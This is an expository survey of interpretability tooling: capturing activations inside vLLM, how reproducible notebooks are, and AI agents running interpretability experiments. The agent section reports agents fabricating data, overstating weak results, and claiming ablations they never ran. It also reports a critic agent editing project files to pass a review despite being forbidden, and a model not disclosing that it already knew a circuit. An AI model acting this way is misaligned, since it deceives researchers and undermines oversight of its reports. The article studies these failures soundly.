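When it was introduced, the feature saved states only for prompt tokens, and the engine had to wait for each write to finish. A researcher who wants activations for generated text can submit the finished text as a new prompt, but this requires another prefill. The pages that hold hidden states also leave less memory for serving requests. According to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, the saved states haven't been through the final normalisation, so a notebook has to apply it when using the logit lens on the last layer.

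### Putting the capture into the recording

Goodfire could give up recorded graphs because it needed only prefill. A monitor that reads activations while the model generates its answer also needs fast decode. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes DMI-Lib, a library that includes the copying operation in the recorded graph.

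A researcher inserts a hook point into the model's code, much as TransformerLens does. The hook point launches a GPU operation, instead of calling a Python function, to copy the activations to a ring buffer. This is a fixed block of memory that the program fills from start to end and then reuses from the start. Because the operation and the buffer's address never change, the engine can record the copy and replay it with the model's other GPU operations.

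A recorded operation can't look up which request each row belongs to, so DMI-Lib tracks this separately. Before each pass, the serving software uses a queue on the CPU to store which hook points will run and which tokens are in the batch. After each copy, the GPU writes a short entry with the data's location and length. A background thread reads these entries in order, transfers the arrays, and matches each array with the next item in the queue. When a model runs on several GPUs, each GPU has its own buffer, and the user joins the pieces afterwards.

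Yu and colleagues tested DMI-Lib on three models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. With Transformers generating text in batches and seven hook points in every layer, DMI-Lib added 0.4 to 6.8 per cent to the running time, PyTorch hooks added 34 to 60 per cent, and NNsight added 54 to 71 per cent. When they replaced the buffer with ordinary Python callbacks on a smaller model, the overhead on a decode pass rose from 5 to 64 per cent. Nearly all the increase came from slower computation rather than moving data, which supports the paper's explanation that callbacks disrupt the engine's optimised path.

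In tests of live serving with vLLM that saved the hidden states from every layer, DMI-Lib added less than 10 per cent to the time per token at up to 16 requests per second. With IBM's vLLM Hook, users waited 10 to 15 times as long for the first token, even at one request per second.

That result is out of date because the test used the first version of vLLM Hook, which prevented the engine from replaying its recorded graphs. Ko and colleagues released version 1 on 4 November 2026, and it lets the engine replay them by default. Its components, called workers, reserve fixed buffers and include their operations in the recording, as DMI-Lib does. Ko and colleagues describe the remaining decoding overhead as small.

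vLLM Hook has three workers, for capturing hidden states, capturing queries and keys, and steering. Separate components called analysers turn the saved arrays into a score. In one example, a probe reads the last prompt token before an AI agent acts and estimates whether the next action will follow an instruction that someone planted in a tool's output. This needs only one vector per request. IBM's *vLLM.hook* reports that, when the plug-in saves only the last token's state, the delay doesn't grow with the length of the prompt.

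### Switching tools on and off

When the capture is recorded in advance, changing the experiment may require a new recording. In *OrigaMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) found that restarting vLLM with Llama-3.1-8B took 28 seconds, about 70 per cent of it spent on recording. Their system, also called OrigaMI, records all the tools an operator might want and can disable any one of them in microseconds. Before each pass, the system updates a table of ones and zeros that determines which tools act on which requests.

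Across nine tools and four models, OrigaMI reduced throughput by about 1.8 per cent on average when running one tool at a time. Sparse autoencoders slow inference more, because each adds large matrix multiplications and takes memory away from the KV cache. Encoding one layer made each token 3 to 9 per cent slower, and encoding five layers made it 14 to 43 per cent slower.

Blum and colleagues also measured steering at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. NNsight increased the time between tokens by 154 per cent and TransformerLens by 443 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent for OrigaMI. The figures for NNsight are much worse than some of those from Yu and colleagues, largely because Blum and colleagues compared it with vLLM replaying recorded graphs, while Yu and colleagues compared it with Transformers. In all three sets of benchmarks, the developers tested their own tool, which came out at or near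 the top. All three found that running Python code in the middle of decode slows generation considerably, but the exact ratios depend on the task, the baseline and the version.

OrigaMI can also read attention weights without giving up FlashAttention's speed. FlashAttention processes each row of the attention pattern in blocks and discards the weights as it goes. OrigaMI's modified version keeps only the weights above a threshold. It can safely discard any weight below the threshold right away, because a token's share of the running total can only fall as later blocks add to that total.

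With a threshold of 0.25, the program processes the row from the "Aunt Sally Aunt" example in two blocks. After the first block, "Aunt" has a provisional weight of 0.269 and "Sally" 0.731, so the program keeps both. The second block adds the other "Aunt", whose weight of 0.090 is too low to keep. This lowers the first two weights to 0.245 and 0.665, so a last check drops the first "Aunt" and leaves "Sally". Since a row sums to 1, at most four weights can reach 0.25, however long the prompt is.

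On prompts of 16,000 tokens, this slowed each token by 4.9 per cent, compared with 22.7 per cent for recalculating the weights separately. The method suits tools that look for strong connections, but it can't recover a head's full pattern or detect many small weights that matter together.

### When there is too much to move

Background copying avoids slowing inference only while the connection between the GPU and the CPU can keep up. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, by DMI-Lib's developers, compares the library's most extensive capture setting for vLLM with vLLM's built-in capture feature on Qwen3-4B. The built-in feature saves 37 arrays per request, while DMI-Lib makes about 438 captures in each forward pass and collects about 13 times as many numbers per token.

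Yu and colleagues overloaded the library by capturing 325 arrays, including full attention patterns, during prefill. The run took about seven to eight times as long as normal, only slightly better than with PyTorch hooks. A larger buffer only delayed the slowdown, because the GPU produced data faster than the connection could transfer it.

A tool then has to either pause the model or lose data. DMI-Lib pauses by default to keep the record complete. Users can instead tell it to stop recording some requests, which in one overloaded test cut the added time from 692 to 56 per cent. Pausing is usually better for an experiment, because leaving out requests made at busy times may bias the dataset. A company monitoring live traffic may prefer to drop data, though it then has to decide which conversations can go unmonitored.

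### Does capturing change the numbers?

Copying an array of activations sometimes changes the model's output, though it shouldn't. To save time, a compiler often merges several steps into one GPU operation and keeps the intermediate results at 32-bit precision. A capture between two of those steps forces the program to write the intermediate result to memory, usually rounded to bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant decimal digits.

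Suppose an intermediate result is 1.003 and the next step multiplies it by 3. The merged operation computes 3.009 and rounds it to 3.015625, the nearest bfloat16 number. If a capture separates the steps, the program must first round 1.003 to 1, and the final result is 3.

Yu and colleagues checked whether each type of capture changed the output of Qwen3-0.6B on vLLM:

| Captured values | Output in bfloat16 | Output in 32-bit precision |
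|---|---|---|
| Token numbers | Identical | Identical |
| Queries and keys | Different | Identical |
| Values, and the output of attention | Identical | Identical |
| MLP inputs, neurons and outputs | Identical | Identical |
| Final normalisation and logits | Identical | Identical |
| Attention scores and patterns | Not available | Not available |

"Identical" here means every bit matched. Queries and keys are a likely place for a difference because Qwen3 normalises and rotates them before use, which gives the compiler several small steps to merge. Capturing the residual stream also left the output identical in 32-bit precision. Capturing it in bfloat16 is worth testing on the model in question, since engines often merge the addition to the stream with the normalisation that follows.

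The table doesn't show how large the differences were. A change in the last digit usually has no visible effect, but it can reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal scores. The rest of the generated text may then diverge. A researcher comparing steered and unsteered runs should therefore keep the same captures on in both, because otherwise a small part of the difference could come from the capturing itself.

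### What speed costs in flexibility

The faster tools offer fewer options than NNsight. vLLM-Lens reads and steers only the residual stream, so studying a single attention head means editing the plug-in's source code. Cooney expects coding agents to make such edits easily, and recommends NNsight or TransformerLens to people who need more flexibility from the start. OrigaMI covers more of the model, including attention heads and the routers that choose between alternative versions of an MLP in some large models, but someone has to place the hooks by hand for each new architecture.

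vLLM-Lens can add a vector at a chosen layer and token, but it has no separate command for patching, which replaces an activation $h$ with an activation $h'$ from another run. A researcher can still patch by adding the difference, since $h + (h' - h) = h'$, apart from rounding. This takes an extra run to record $h$, which must use the same prompt as the patched run.

Conditions are harder. A recorded graph contains the same operations every time, so it has no room for the `if` statements that NNsight allows, and the condition has to become part of the arithmetic:

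$$h' = h + m\,v, \qquad m = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \cos(h_{12}, c) > \theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

One of OrigaMI's examples applies this principle by comparing the hidden state at layer 12 with a vector $c$ that represents harmful requests, and adding a refusal vector $v$ at layers 15 to 23 if the hidden state is similar enough to $c$. OrigaMI provides GPU operations for both steps, but researchers have to write their own operation for a new kind of condition. EasySteer, another steering tool for vLLM, handles simple vectors inside the recording and runs more complex interventions from Python between recorded segments, which reduced throughput by up to 39 per cent in Blum and colleagues' tests.

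All of these tools are a poor fit for methods that need gradients, because inference engines run only the forward pass. For instance, computing the matrices for a Jacobian lens still requires ordinary PyTorch, although an engine could supply the activations that a researcher later applies them to.

Plug-ins also depend on parts of the engine that change quickly. At the time of the vLLM-Lens benchmark, NNsight supported only vLLM 0.15.1. By July 2026, NVIDIA's *vLLM Release 26.07* included version 0.24.0. A researcher who needs a newly released model may have to wait until the plug-in supports a version of vLLM that can run it.

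Ko and colleagues expect researchers to find the important layers and heads with other tools first, then list them in a configuration file that vLLM Hook uses on the deployed model. They advise keeping that list as short as possible, because every additional capture takes time and memory.

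## Can a result found in a notebook be reproduced?

The code shown in a notebook may not be the code that produced the numbers below it, because the kernel keeps the effects of every cell run since it started, including cells the researcher has since edited or deleted. A notebook also has no list of the changes made to the model, unlike vLLM Hook, a plug-in whose configuration file lists every change it will make.

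### A hook that outlives its cell

Take Nanda's ablation of one head in GPT-2 small again. The first cell loads the model and saves its loss on the test passage, 3.999, as a baseline. The second cell attaches a hook:

```python
def zero_head(value, hook):
    value[:, :, 8, :] = 0
    return value

model.add_hook("blocks.0.attn.hook_v", zero_head)
model(text, return_type="loss")
```

The loss rises to 5.453. The researcher records it, deletes the cell to keep the notebook tidy, and moves on to a head in the sixth layer that happens to make no difference on this passage. The third cell attaches a hook to this head in the same way, and the loss is still 5.453 because the first hook is still zeroing the head in the first layer. Subtracting the saved baseline gives 1.454, which the researcher wrongly reports as the effect of the sixth-layer head.

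Measuring the baseline again would give 5.453 and an effect of zero, which happens to be right. But every later experiment would still use a model with a missing head. If another head partly makes up for the loss, that head will look more important than it is in the intact model.

Anyone who opens the saved notebook and runs it from the top will get 3.999 both times. The only sign of the deleted cell is that the execution counters, the numbers Jupyter prints beside the cells, jump from 1 to 3.

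Deleting a cell is one of three sources of hidden state that Pimentel, Murta and colleagues (2019) describe in *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*. The other two are running a cell again and editing it after it has run. All three affect hooks:

| What the researcher does | What the model does afterwards |
|---|---|
| Deletes the cell | Keeps zeroing head 8 |
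| Changes 8 to 3 without running the cell again | Keeps zeroing head 8, though the notebook shows 3 |
| Changes 8 to 3 and runs the cell again | Zeroes both heads |
| Runs a cell that adds a steering vector twice | Adds the vector twice |

In plain PyTorch, running the cell twice also makes the first hook harder to remove. The variable `handle` now refers to the second hook, so `handle.remove()` leaves the first one attached.

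### Removing hooks reliably

The safest approach is to give each hook a limited life:

```python
with model.hooks(fwd_hooks=[("blocks.0.attn.hook_v", zero_head)]):
    ablated = model(text, return_type="loss")
```

TransformerLens removes the hook when the program leaves the block, so the next ordinary run gives 3.999 again. `run_with_hooks` removes its hooks after a single run, and an intervention in an NNsight trace applies only to that trace.

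A researcher who needs a hook to last for several runs can add it with `add_hook` and later remove it with `model.reset_hooks()`. Calling `model.reset_hooks()` at the top of each experiment's cell is an easy precaution. It is also worth calling after any crash, because an error inside a hook can prevent the automatic cleanup, according to TransformerLens' demonstration notebook. An ordinary reset does not remove hooks marked as permanent. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* gives `remove_all_hook_fns(including_permanent=True)` for clearing those.

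A reset doesn't fix anything the notebook computed while the hook was attached. A cache or steering vector saved during that time is still wrong, and so is a probe trained on those activations. A reset also doesn't undo edits to the weights, so the researcher has to reload the model to remove them.

### How often do notebooks give the same result twice?

Pimentel and colleagues collected 1.4 million notebooks posted to GitHub by April 2018. They tried to run 863,878 of them, all Python notebooks with a clear record of the order in which their cells had run. Only 24.11 per cent finished without an error, and 4.03 per cent reproduced the saved results. Missing libraries caused the most failures, followed by undefined variables and missing files.

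The 4 per cent figure is partly a result of the method. The researchers stopped each notebook after five minutes and ran its cells in the order of the execution counters, which may not be the order the author intended. In a follow-up about two years later, trying different orders raised the rate of matching results from 4.90 to 15.04 per cent, according to *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025).

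Newer studies suggest that many failures are superficial, but they don't suggest that notebooks have become reliable. *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?* (2025) covers 42,546 popular notebooks, of which 34,659 didn't run. It classifies only 21.3 per cent as beyond restoring. But some repairs used a language model to invent missing input data, which can get the code running but can't recover the original result.

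Kashiwa, Kurdak and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality*, tried to reproduce 19 notebooks from papers published in *Nature* in 2024, spending up to an hour on problems with each. Two were fully reproducible, and 11 failed because data files were missing. The sample was small and excluded notebooks that needed special hardware, which would rule out many that study large language models.

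The closest evidence on interpretability comes from Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*. They ran the code of 30 interpretability projects, and more than 90 per cent failed at least one test of reproducibility. The standard was strict, because a single failure in three automated runs counted as failing the test. AI agents had written 20 of the 30 projects, but the human-written ones had problems too. One included a notebook that nobody could open because its file lacked a closing brace.

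### What each remedy fixes

Restarting the kernel and running every cell in order exposes nearly all hidden notebook state. This takes seconds with GPT-2 small, but a very large model takes much longer to load, so people are more tempted to skip the restart.

Pinning means recording the exact version of each library, for example `transformers==4.53.0`. This protects a notebook from changes such as the one that altered what a layer returns. A list of versions is useful only if it is complete and installs correctly. Pimentel and colleagues tried to run 118,483 notebooks that came with a list of required libraries, and installation failed for 75,059. They advise testing the list in a clean environment before publishing it. A researcher should also record which version of the model's weights the notebook loaded.

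Identical code can give different numbers on different hardware. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests methods for detecting when an intervention produces the right answer through the wrong mechanism. Running one GPT-2 experiment on a different GPU changed several detection scores by up to 0.21 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), because small numerical differences led the optimisation to a different solution. For experiments that involve training or optimisation, an average over several runs is therefore more informative than the result of a single run.

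The notebook program marimo handles cell order by working out which variables each cell defines and uses. When one cell changes, marimo reruns the cells that depend on it or marks them as out of date. Deleting a cell also deletes its variables. But marimo doesn't track changes made inside an existing object, such as attaching a hook to a model. In the example above, deleting the second cell would remove the name `zero_head`, but the model would still hold the function and keep calling it. Marimo users therefore still need either to use scoped hooks or to load the model and attach the hook in the same cell.

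With pyvene, a researcher can save an intervention as data, so that it doesn't depend on which notebook cells were run before it or in what order. To repeat the whole experiment, someone also needs the prompts, the model and the code that calculates the score.

### Murano

Murano extends this idea to the rest of the experiment. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, August 2026), from a group at the Technical University of Darmstadt, presents the tool as a way to combine existing libraries without writing code to translate between them. Murano accesses the model through nnterp and NNsight, and uses SAELens for sparse autoencoders.

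An experiment in Murano is a pipeline, which is an ordered list of steps. Each step declares what it needs and what it produces, and the steps pass their results along in a shared container. A logit lens takes two steps:

```python
model = MuranoModel("gpt2")
steps = [LoadPrompts(["The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"]), LogitLens(model)]
results = Pipeline(steps).run()
lens = results["logit_lens"]
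```

`LoadPrompts` stores the text under the name `prompts`. `LogitLens` reads `prompts`, runs the model, and stores its readout for every layer. If `LogitLens` came first, Murano would stop before running it because its input would be missing. Calling `validate()` beforehand checks the whole list of steps without running the model.

Steps also need a common way to refer to parts of the model. Murano calls these references nodes. For example, the node `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1` refers to the query of head 3 in layer 5 at the last token. One step can select the most important heads and pass their nodes to another that ablates them, so nobody has to copy head numbers by hand, though some steps accept only certain kinds of node.

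A pipeline makes the order of an experiment explicit, but hidden state can still affect the results. Murano can continue from a container that already holds results, so a new run may use a value left over from an old one. It warns when two steps store results under the same name, but it doesn't check whether a step's output has its declared type. A hook that someone attached by hand to the underlying PyTorch model would also stay attached.

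To test Murano, its developers repeated parts of two published studies. The first identified the heads that help GPT-2 small to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". According to that study, three of these heads copy the name, and in the repeat they again had the strongest effects in the expected direction. Another result held for only two of the three. Replacing all three heads' outputs with their averages barely changed the logit difference, from 3.484 to 3.520, so the test didn't show that the heads are necessary. Other heads may have compensated, as in the "Aunt Sally" experiment.

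The second study found a direction in Llama 2 13B that separates true statements from false ones. In the reproduction, adding this direction to false statements closed 0.88 of the gap between the model's scores for true and false statements, compared with 0.85 in the original. Subtracting it from true statements closed 0.98 of the gap, compared with 0.97. Probe accuracy matched less closely, differing by up to 10.5 percentage points.

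The search over heads took 17 statements in Murano and 35 in NNsight, and the truth direction took 10 in Murano and 14 in NNsight. These counts leave out shared setup code. The developers' tests show that Murano can express real experiments, but they say they didn't measure whether it reduces errors or makes results easier to reproduce.

### Rerunning code and replicating a finding

Running the same code again tests whether the software and data are complete. It can't reveal a mistake in the code, because the rerun repeats the mistake. Replication means testing the claim with new code or under new conditions.

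In one of Bai and colleagues' cases, a project on how GPT-2 predicts acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66 between the scores of a proposed circuit and those of the full model. An evaluator rebuilt the experiment from the written instructions and got 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention. Rerunning that code would have given 0.66 and seemed to confirm the result.

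Published code makes replication much easier. *RECLAIM* (2026) tested whether AI agents can reproduce machine-learning papers. The strongest agent succeeded with 41 per cent of papers that came with code, data and weights, and 12 per cent of those without code.

### Other prompts

A circuit is a set of connections between a model's components that accounts for some behaviour. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change when researchers repeat the search. They compared each pair of circuits with the Jaccard index:

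$$J = \frac{\text{connections in both circuits}}{\text{connections in either circuit}}$$

Repeating the search on 100 random samples, drawn with repeats allowed from the same set of prompts, gave circuits with an average overlap of 0.561. At that overlap, two circuits of 20 connections share about 14. Paraphrasing the prompts gave an overlap of 0.799, or about 18 of 20 connections shared.

The choice of settings could matter far more. In one test on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of the method found circuits of 28 and 10 connections, with only three in common. Yet both circuits disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so they scored about the same on the usual measure of quality. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

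*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reports a result for paraphrases that looks reassuring but covers only two of the paper's three tasks. On the third, choosing a singular or plural verb, they found that GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups depending on the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. An average over both templates would describe a mechanism that the model may never use. They also developed a search method that gives more stable results on resampled prompts, so some of the instability comes from the tools, but the dependence on templates seems to come from the model.

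### Other random seeds

A random seed sets an autoencoder's starting values for training, and changing the seed can change the features it learns from the same data. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B and found that only 30 per cent of features were shared between seeds. A claim about feature 7,000 in one autoencoder may therefore not hold for feature 7,000 in another trained with a different seed.

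In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that recur across autoencoders carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The other features often divide the same small region of activation space in different ways. Training a second autoencoder takes a lot of compute, but it is a good way to test whether a feature that matters to an argument recurs.

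Results can also depend on the random seed used to train the language model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models made for research on training. Heads that attend to the previous token, which induction heads rely on, appeared at about the same point in training in all of these models, but their position in the model varied much more. A finding that layer 3, head 1 attends to the previous token may therefore fail to replicate with another seed, even though the more general finding that the model develops such a head replicates well.

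### Other models

Some findings carry over between models if researchers translate them first. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used unlabelled prompts to fit a linear map from one model's residual stream to another's. They then transferred a direction that controls refusal, and two directions for reading out other properties, between 110 pairs of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. How well the transfer worked depended on whether the prompts covered the relevant kind of text.

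Claims about how a model reaches its answer are harder to transfer. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes in advance. Features for possible rhyme words were active at the line break, before the model wrote the next line. In a test on 25 poems, when researchers replaced those features at the line break with features for another word, the model ended the line with that word 70 per cent of the time.

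Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried this on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Steering again worked at only one position, so a plot of the results looks much like Anthropic's. But steering at the line break had no such effect. The position that worked was at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyme word, where an intervention can simply push the model towards that word.

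Jacopin had to find the features by a different method from Anthropic's and might have missed the ones that carry a plan. A further test used no features. It replaced the whole residual stream at the line break, in every layer, with the one from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

This is good evidence that these small models don't store a rhyme at the line break, but weak evidence about Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is far larger. Jacopin notes that *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) did reproduce rhyme planning in Qwen3 models and argues that it develops as models grow. Hanna and Ameisen released their code and data, and the experiments run on a single GPU with 40 GB of memory. Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the original experiment, because the model and the transcoder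 are proprietary.

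## How well do AI agents run interpretability experiments in notebooks?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that it can call tools, read the results and choose its next step. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can already write and run a patching experiment from a short description. In a November 2025 talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan called the field a "dream problem" for such agents, because most experiments need only a model and some computing power, and an agent can test many claims by intervening on the model. Tan thought the bottleneck had already moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them.

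### Scribe works in a live kernel

Most coding agents write a script and then execute it, so even a misspelled variable can mean reloading a large model. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (October 2025) describes Scribe, an agent that works in a Jupyter notebook instead.

Scribe sends code to the kernel as a tool call. The kernel runs it and returns what a person would see under the cell, including text, error messages and images. After an error, the agent can fix and rerun just the broken cell. Goodfire released a version of the notebook tool that also works with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, along with a set of interpretability tasks to try it on.

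The agent records every step of an experiment in one notebook with a timestamp and a descriptive name. Agents working with scripts tended to leave many near-duplicate files with names like `run_analysis_fixed_parallel.py`, which made their work hard to check. Keeping each experiment in one notebook avoids this, though an agent that edits and reruns cells can create hidden state, just as a person can.

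In an early test, Goodfire gave Scribe the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, along with code for loading Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, and a sparse autoencoder for it. The agent had an open-ended request to find interesting features related to known biology. One feature it reported, number 2812, was active on DNA that codes for ribosomal RNA (rRNA), part of the cell's protein-making machinery. Researchers at Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already described this feature in the Evo 2 paper. The rediscovery shows that an agent can make a real finding from an open-ended request, but a single run that the company chose to publish is weak evidence of how often this happens.

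### Mistakes that look like results

Research has no equivalent of the tests a software agent can run to check a bug fix, and Goodfire found that its agents tended to be optimistic when they had to judge their own results. When a bug or a blocked download stopped them from finishing, some agents invented data and plotted the trend they had expected.

Others reported weak results favourably, for instance by calling an F1 score of 0.5 a meaningful signal. F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positive cases it finds. If half the test cases are positive, answering "yes" every time scores 0.67.

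Agents also mistook bugs for discoveries, accepting 100 per cent accuracy without checking for an error. Tan describes failures that are harder to spot from a written report. One agent said it had run ablations that weren't in its code. Another "validated" a circuit by checking whether each component was on its own list of components.

Goodfire uses other agents as critics. Some review a finished experiment, while others watch it in progress and intervene when the agent takes a shortcut. In one case, GPT-5 read a transcript and found an error in code Claude Sonnet 4 had written for an experiment. Using a different model as the critic makes sense because two copies of the same model may miss the same mistake. For the same reason, I expect agreement between several copies of one agent, which Goodfire counts as replication, to be weaker evidence than agreement between independent researchers.

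To measure how well a critic works, Bai and colleagues had their MechEvalAgent, built on Claude Code and Scribe, review the 30 projects discussed in the previous section. It looked for code that failed to run and checked whether the conclusions followed from the evidence. Eighty per cent of the projects failed at least one of the checks on their conclusions. One research agent claimed strong support for a circuit whose logit difference was −4.2 per cent of the full model's, which means the circuit slightly favoured the wrong answer.

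Human reviewers found 87 problems in these projects. The critic found 67 of them and 51 others. It usually took less than half an hour to review a project by an agent, while people took 2.2 hours on average across all projects. The critic's agreement with the human reviewers fell from above 80 per cent to about 45 per cent when it could read the code but not run it, or could read only the report.

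The comparison favours the critic somewhat, because it reviewed each project three times and a failure in any run counted, whereas one person reviewed each project once. The human reviewers were also authors of the paper. In early runs, the critic sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this, so the developers restricted its file access and tracked every change.

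Coding agents usually have rules about which files they may change and which commands they may run, but Goodfire warns that these rules may not cover code sent to a separate notebook server. Anyone who gives an agent a kernel should therefore run the kernel in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own permissions.

### Seer prepares the sandbox

Seer is an open-source library that builds such an environment from a short description, in which the researcher lists the GPU, models, software packages and any code from earlier papers. Seer then starts a sandbox on Modal, a company that rents out GPUs. It loads the model and connects an agent to a notebook in the sandbox. The researcher can watch the notebook as the agent works, save a snapshot of the sandbox, or start several identical sandboxes to compare agents.

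Seer's developers say that a typical experiment takes 10 to 60 minutes on an A100 GPU costing $1 to $2 an hour. The GPU time for each experiment therefore costs roughly $0.17 to $2, and the agent's own model is an additional cost.

The setup also determines what information the agent has at the start. In one of Seer's examples, the agent investigates a model trained to assume its user is a woman. The model's name ends in "user-female", which would give away the answer, so the researcher sets `hidden=True` to keep the name from the agent.

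In Seer's ordinary sandbox, the agent can run any code in the notebook. A `ScopedSandbox` instead lets it call only the functions that the researcher has marked:

```python
@expose
def top_tokens(text: str) -> list:
    inputs = tokenizer(text, return_tensors="pt").to(model.device)
    best = model(**inputs).logits[0, -1].topk(5).indices
    return [tokenizer.decode(i) for i in best]
```

An agent with only this function could see the five most likely next tokens for any text, but it couldn't read activations or steer the model. Seer recommends the full notebook for exploration and the restricted version for controlled experiments.

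### What fixed tools save, and what they cost

In a study posted on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne gave a fixed set of tools to an agent that explains sparse autoencoder features. They considered giving it a notebook instead but expected this to cost more and be harder to debug. With the fixed tools, the agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. Explaining all of the roughly 16,000 features in their autoencoder would therefore cost about $6,000 to $27,000.

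The agent could look at passages that activated a feature strongly or weakly, write its own test sentences, steer the model, and save notes. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared it with Delphi, a library from the research group EleutherAI that shows a language model some activating passages and asks for an explanation. Human experts also wrote explanations, using Neuronpedia. To score an explanation, a language model used it to predict which passages would activate the feature (detection) and which tokens were responsible (fuzzing). A third score used embeddings. The results for 27 features, in per cent, were:

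| Source of the explanation | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 |
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 |

The agent's extra experiments didn't raise its average score above Delphi's. But the low scores for human explanations suggest a problem with the scoring. For example, one feature responds to "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and to "to" in "to date". A human explanation that covered all of these cases scored 59 per cent on detection, while Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 per cent. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scoring model struggles to apply an explanation with several qualifications, even when they are right.

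The scores also distorted the agent's behaviour. On one feature, it tested four theories and then rewrote its explanation 45 times in pursuit of a 2 per cent gain, without running another experiment. It rarely used the steering tool, because learning how a feature affects the output didn't improve the score. Yet Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15 per cent of the features are best described by that effect.

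The study didn't test the notebook version, so it doesn't show which kind of access gives better explanations. Fixed tools make sense for a job that an agent will repeat thousands of times, but they are a worse fit for open-ended research, where nobody can list the necessary operations in advance.

### Does refining an explanation help?

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando gave their agents more freedom in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (May 2026). Their system, InterpAgent, works in a shared Python environment with TransformerLens and SAELens. One part looks for features that distinguish one group of prompts from another. A second part explains a feature by writing prompts that should activate it and similar ones that shouldn't, running them, and revising the explanation where its predictions fail.

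The paper compared a one-shot explanation of each feature with refined versions from up to four rounds, using a combination of seven measures to choose the best. A refined version was best for 64 per cent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. The paper describes this as a consistent improvement.

I don't think the figures support that. Each original explanation was compared with four refined ones, so a refined one would win 80 per cent of the time even if all five were equally good. The Gemini and Claude results are about what chance would produce, and the Claude test covered only 60 features. With GPT-4o mini, the original won nearly twice as often as chance would predict, so the typical revision may have been worse than the original. A fairer test would also give the one-shot method four more attempts.

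Refinement can still help with individual features. In one example, the original explanation mentioned expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. The refined version added that the feature responded to informal French.

### Grading agents against published circuits

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on six circuits that researchers had already explained. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1. For each circuit, it received a list of the components and 20 example prompts. Its tools, built with TransformerLens, were a logit lens, activation patching, attention patterns and a function for finding token positions. For each component, the agent proposed several hypotheses, chose experiments to test them, and repeated the process, making 14.2 tool calls on average.

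As a baseline, the same model received the results of a standard set of experiments and wrote its explanations in one pass. GPT-5 then tried to match each explanation to one from the original papers. Explanations from both systems often agreed with the published ones, but the agent did no better overall than the baseline.

Haklay and colleagues doubt that agreement with published work is a good test of an agent. An earlier paper had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary passages and found that the head gave its largest attention weight to the previous token in only 42 per cent of them. An agent that correctly reported this could lose marks for disagreeing with the earlier paper.

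The agent may also know the answer already. When asked about the GPT-2 small circuit for sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store", Claude could list the heads and their functions without running an experiment. During the tests, it didn't mention recognising the task and mostly avoided the original paper's terminology, so someone reading its explanations could easily have missed that it already knew the circuit.

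The researchers mixed the agent's experimental results with shuffled ones to test whether it was relying on memory. Its performance barely changed until shuffled values made up more than 70 per cent of the mixture, then fell sharply. The agent was therefore using the experiments to some extent, though memory may have helped it cope with moderate noise.

They also proposed a test that doesn't need a published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. The size of the change gives a distance between the heads, which can show whether an agent has grouped similar heads together. For each head, the silhouette score is

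$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is its average distance to the other heads in its group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group. For example, distances of 0.20 and 0.25 give a score of 0.2. The score can range from −1 to 1, and higher is better. The averages were:

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-pass baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
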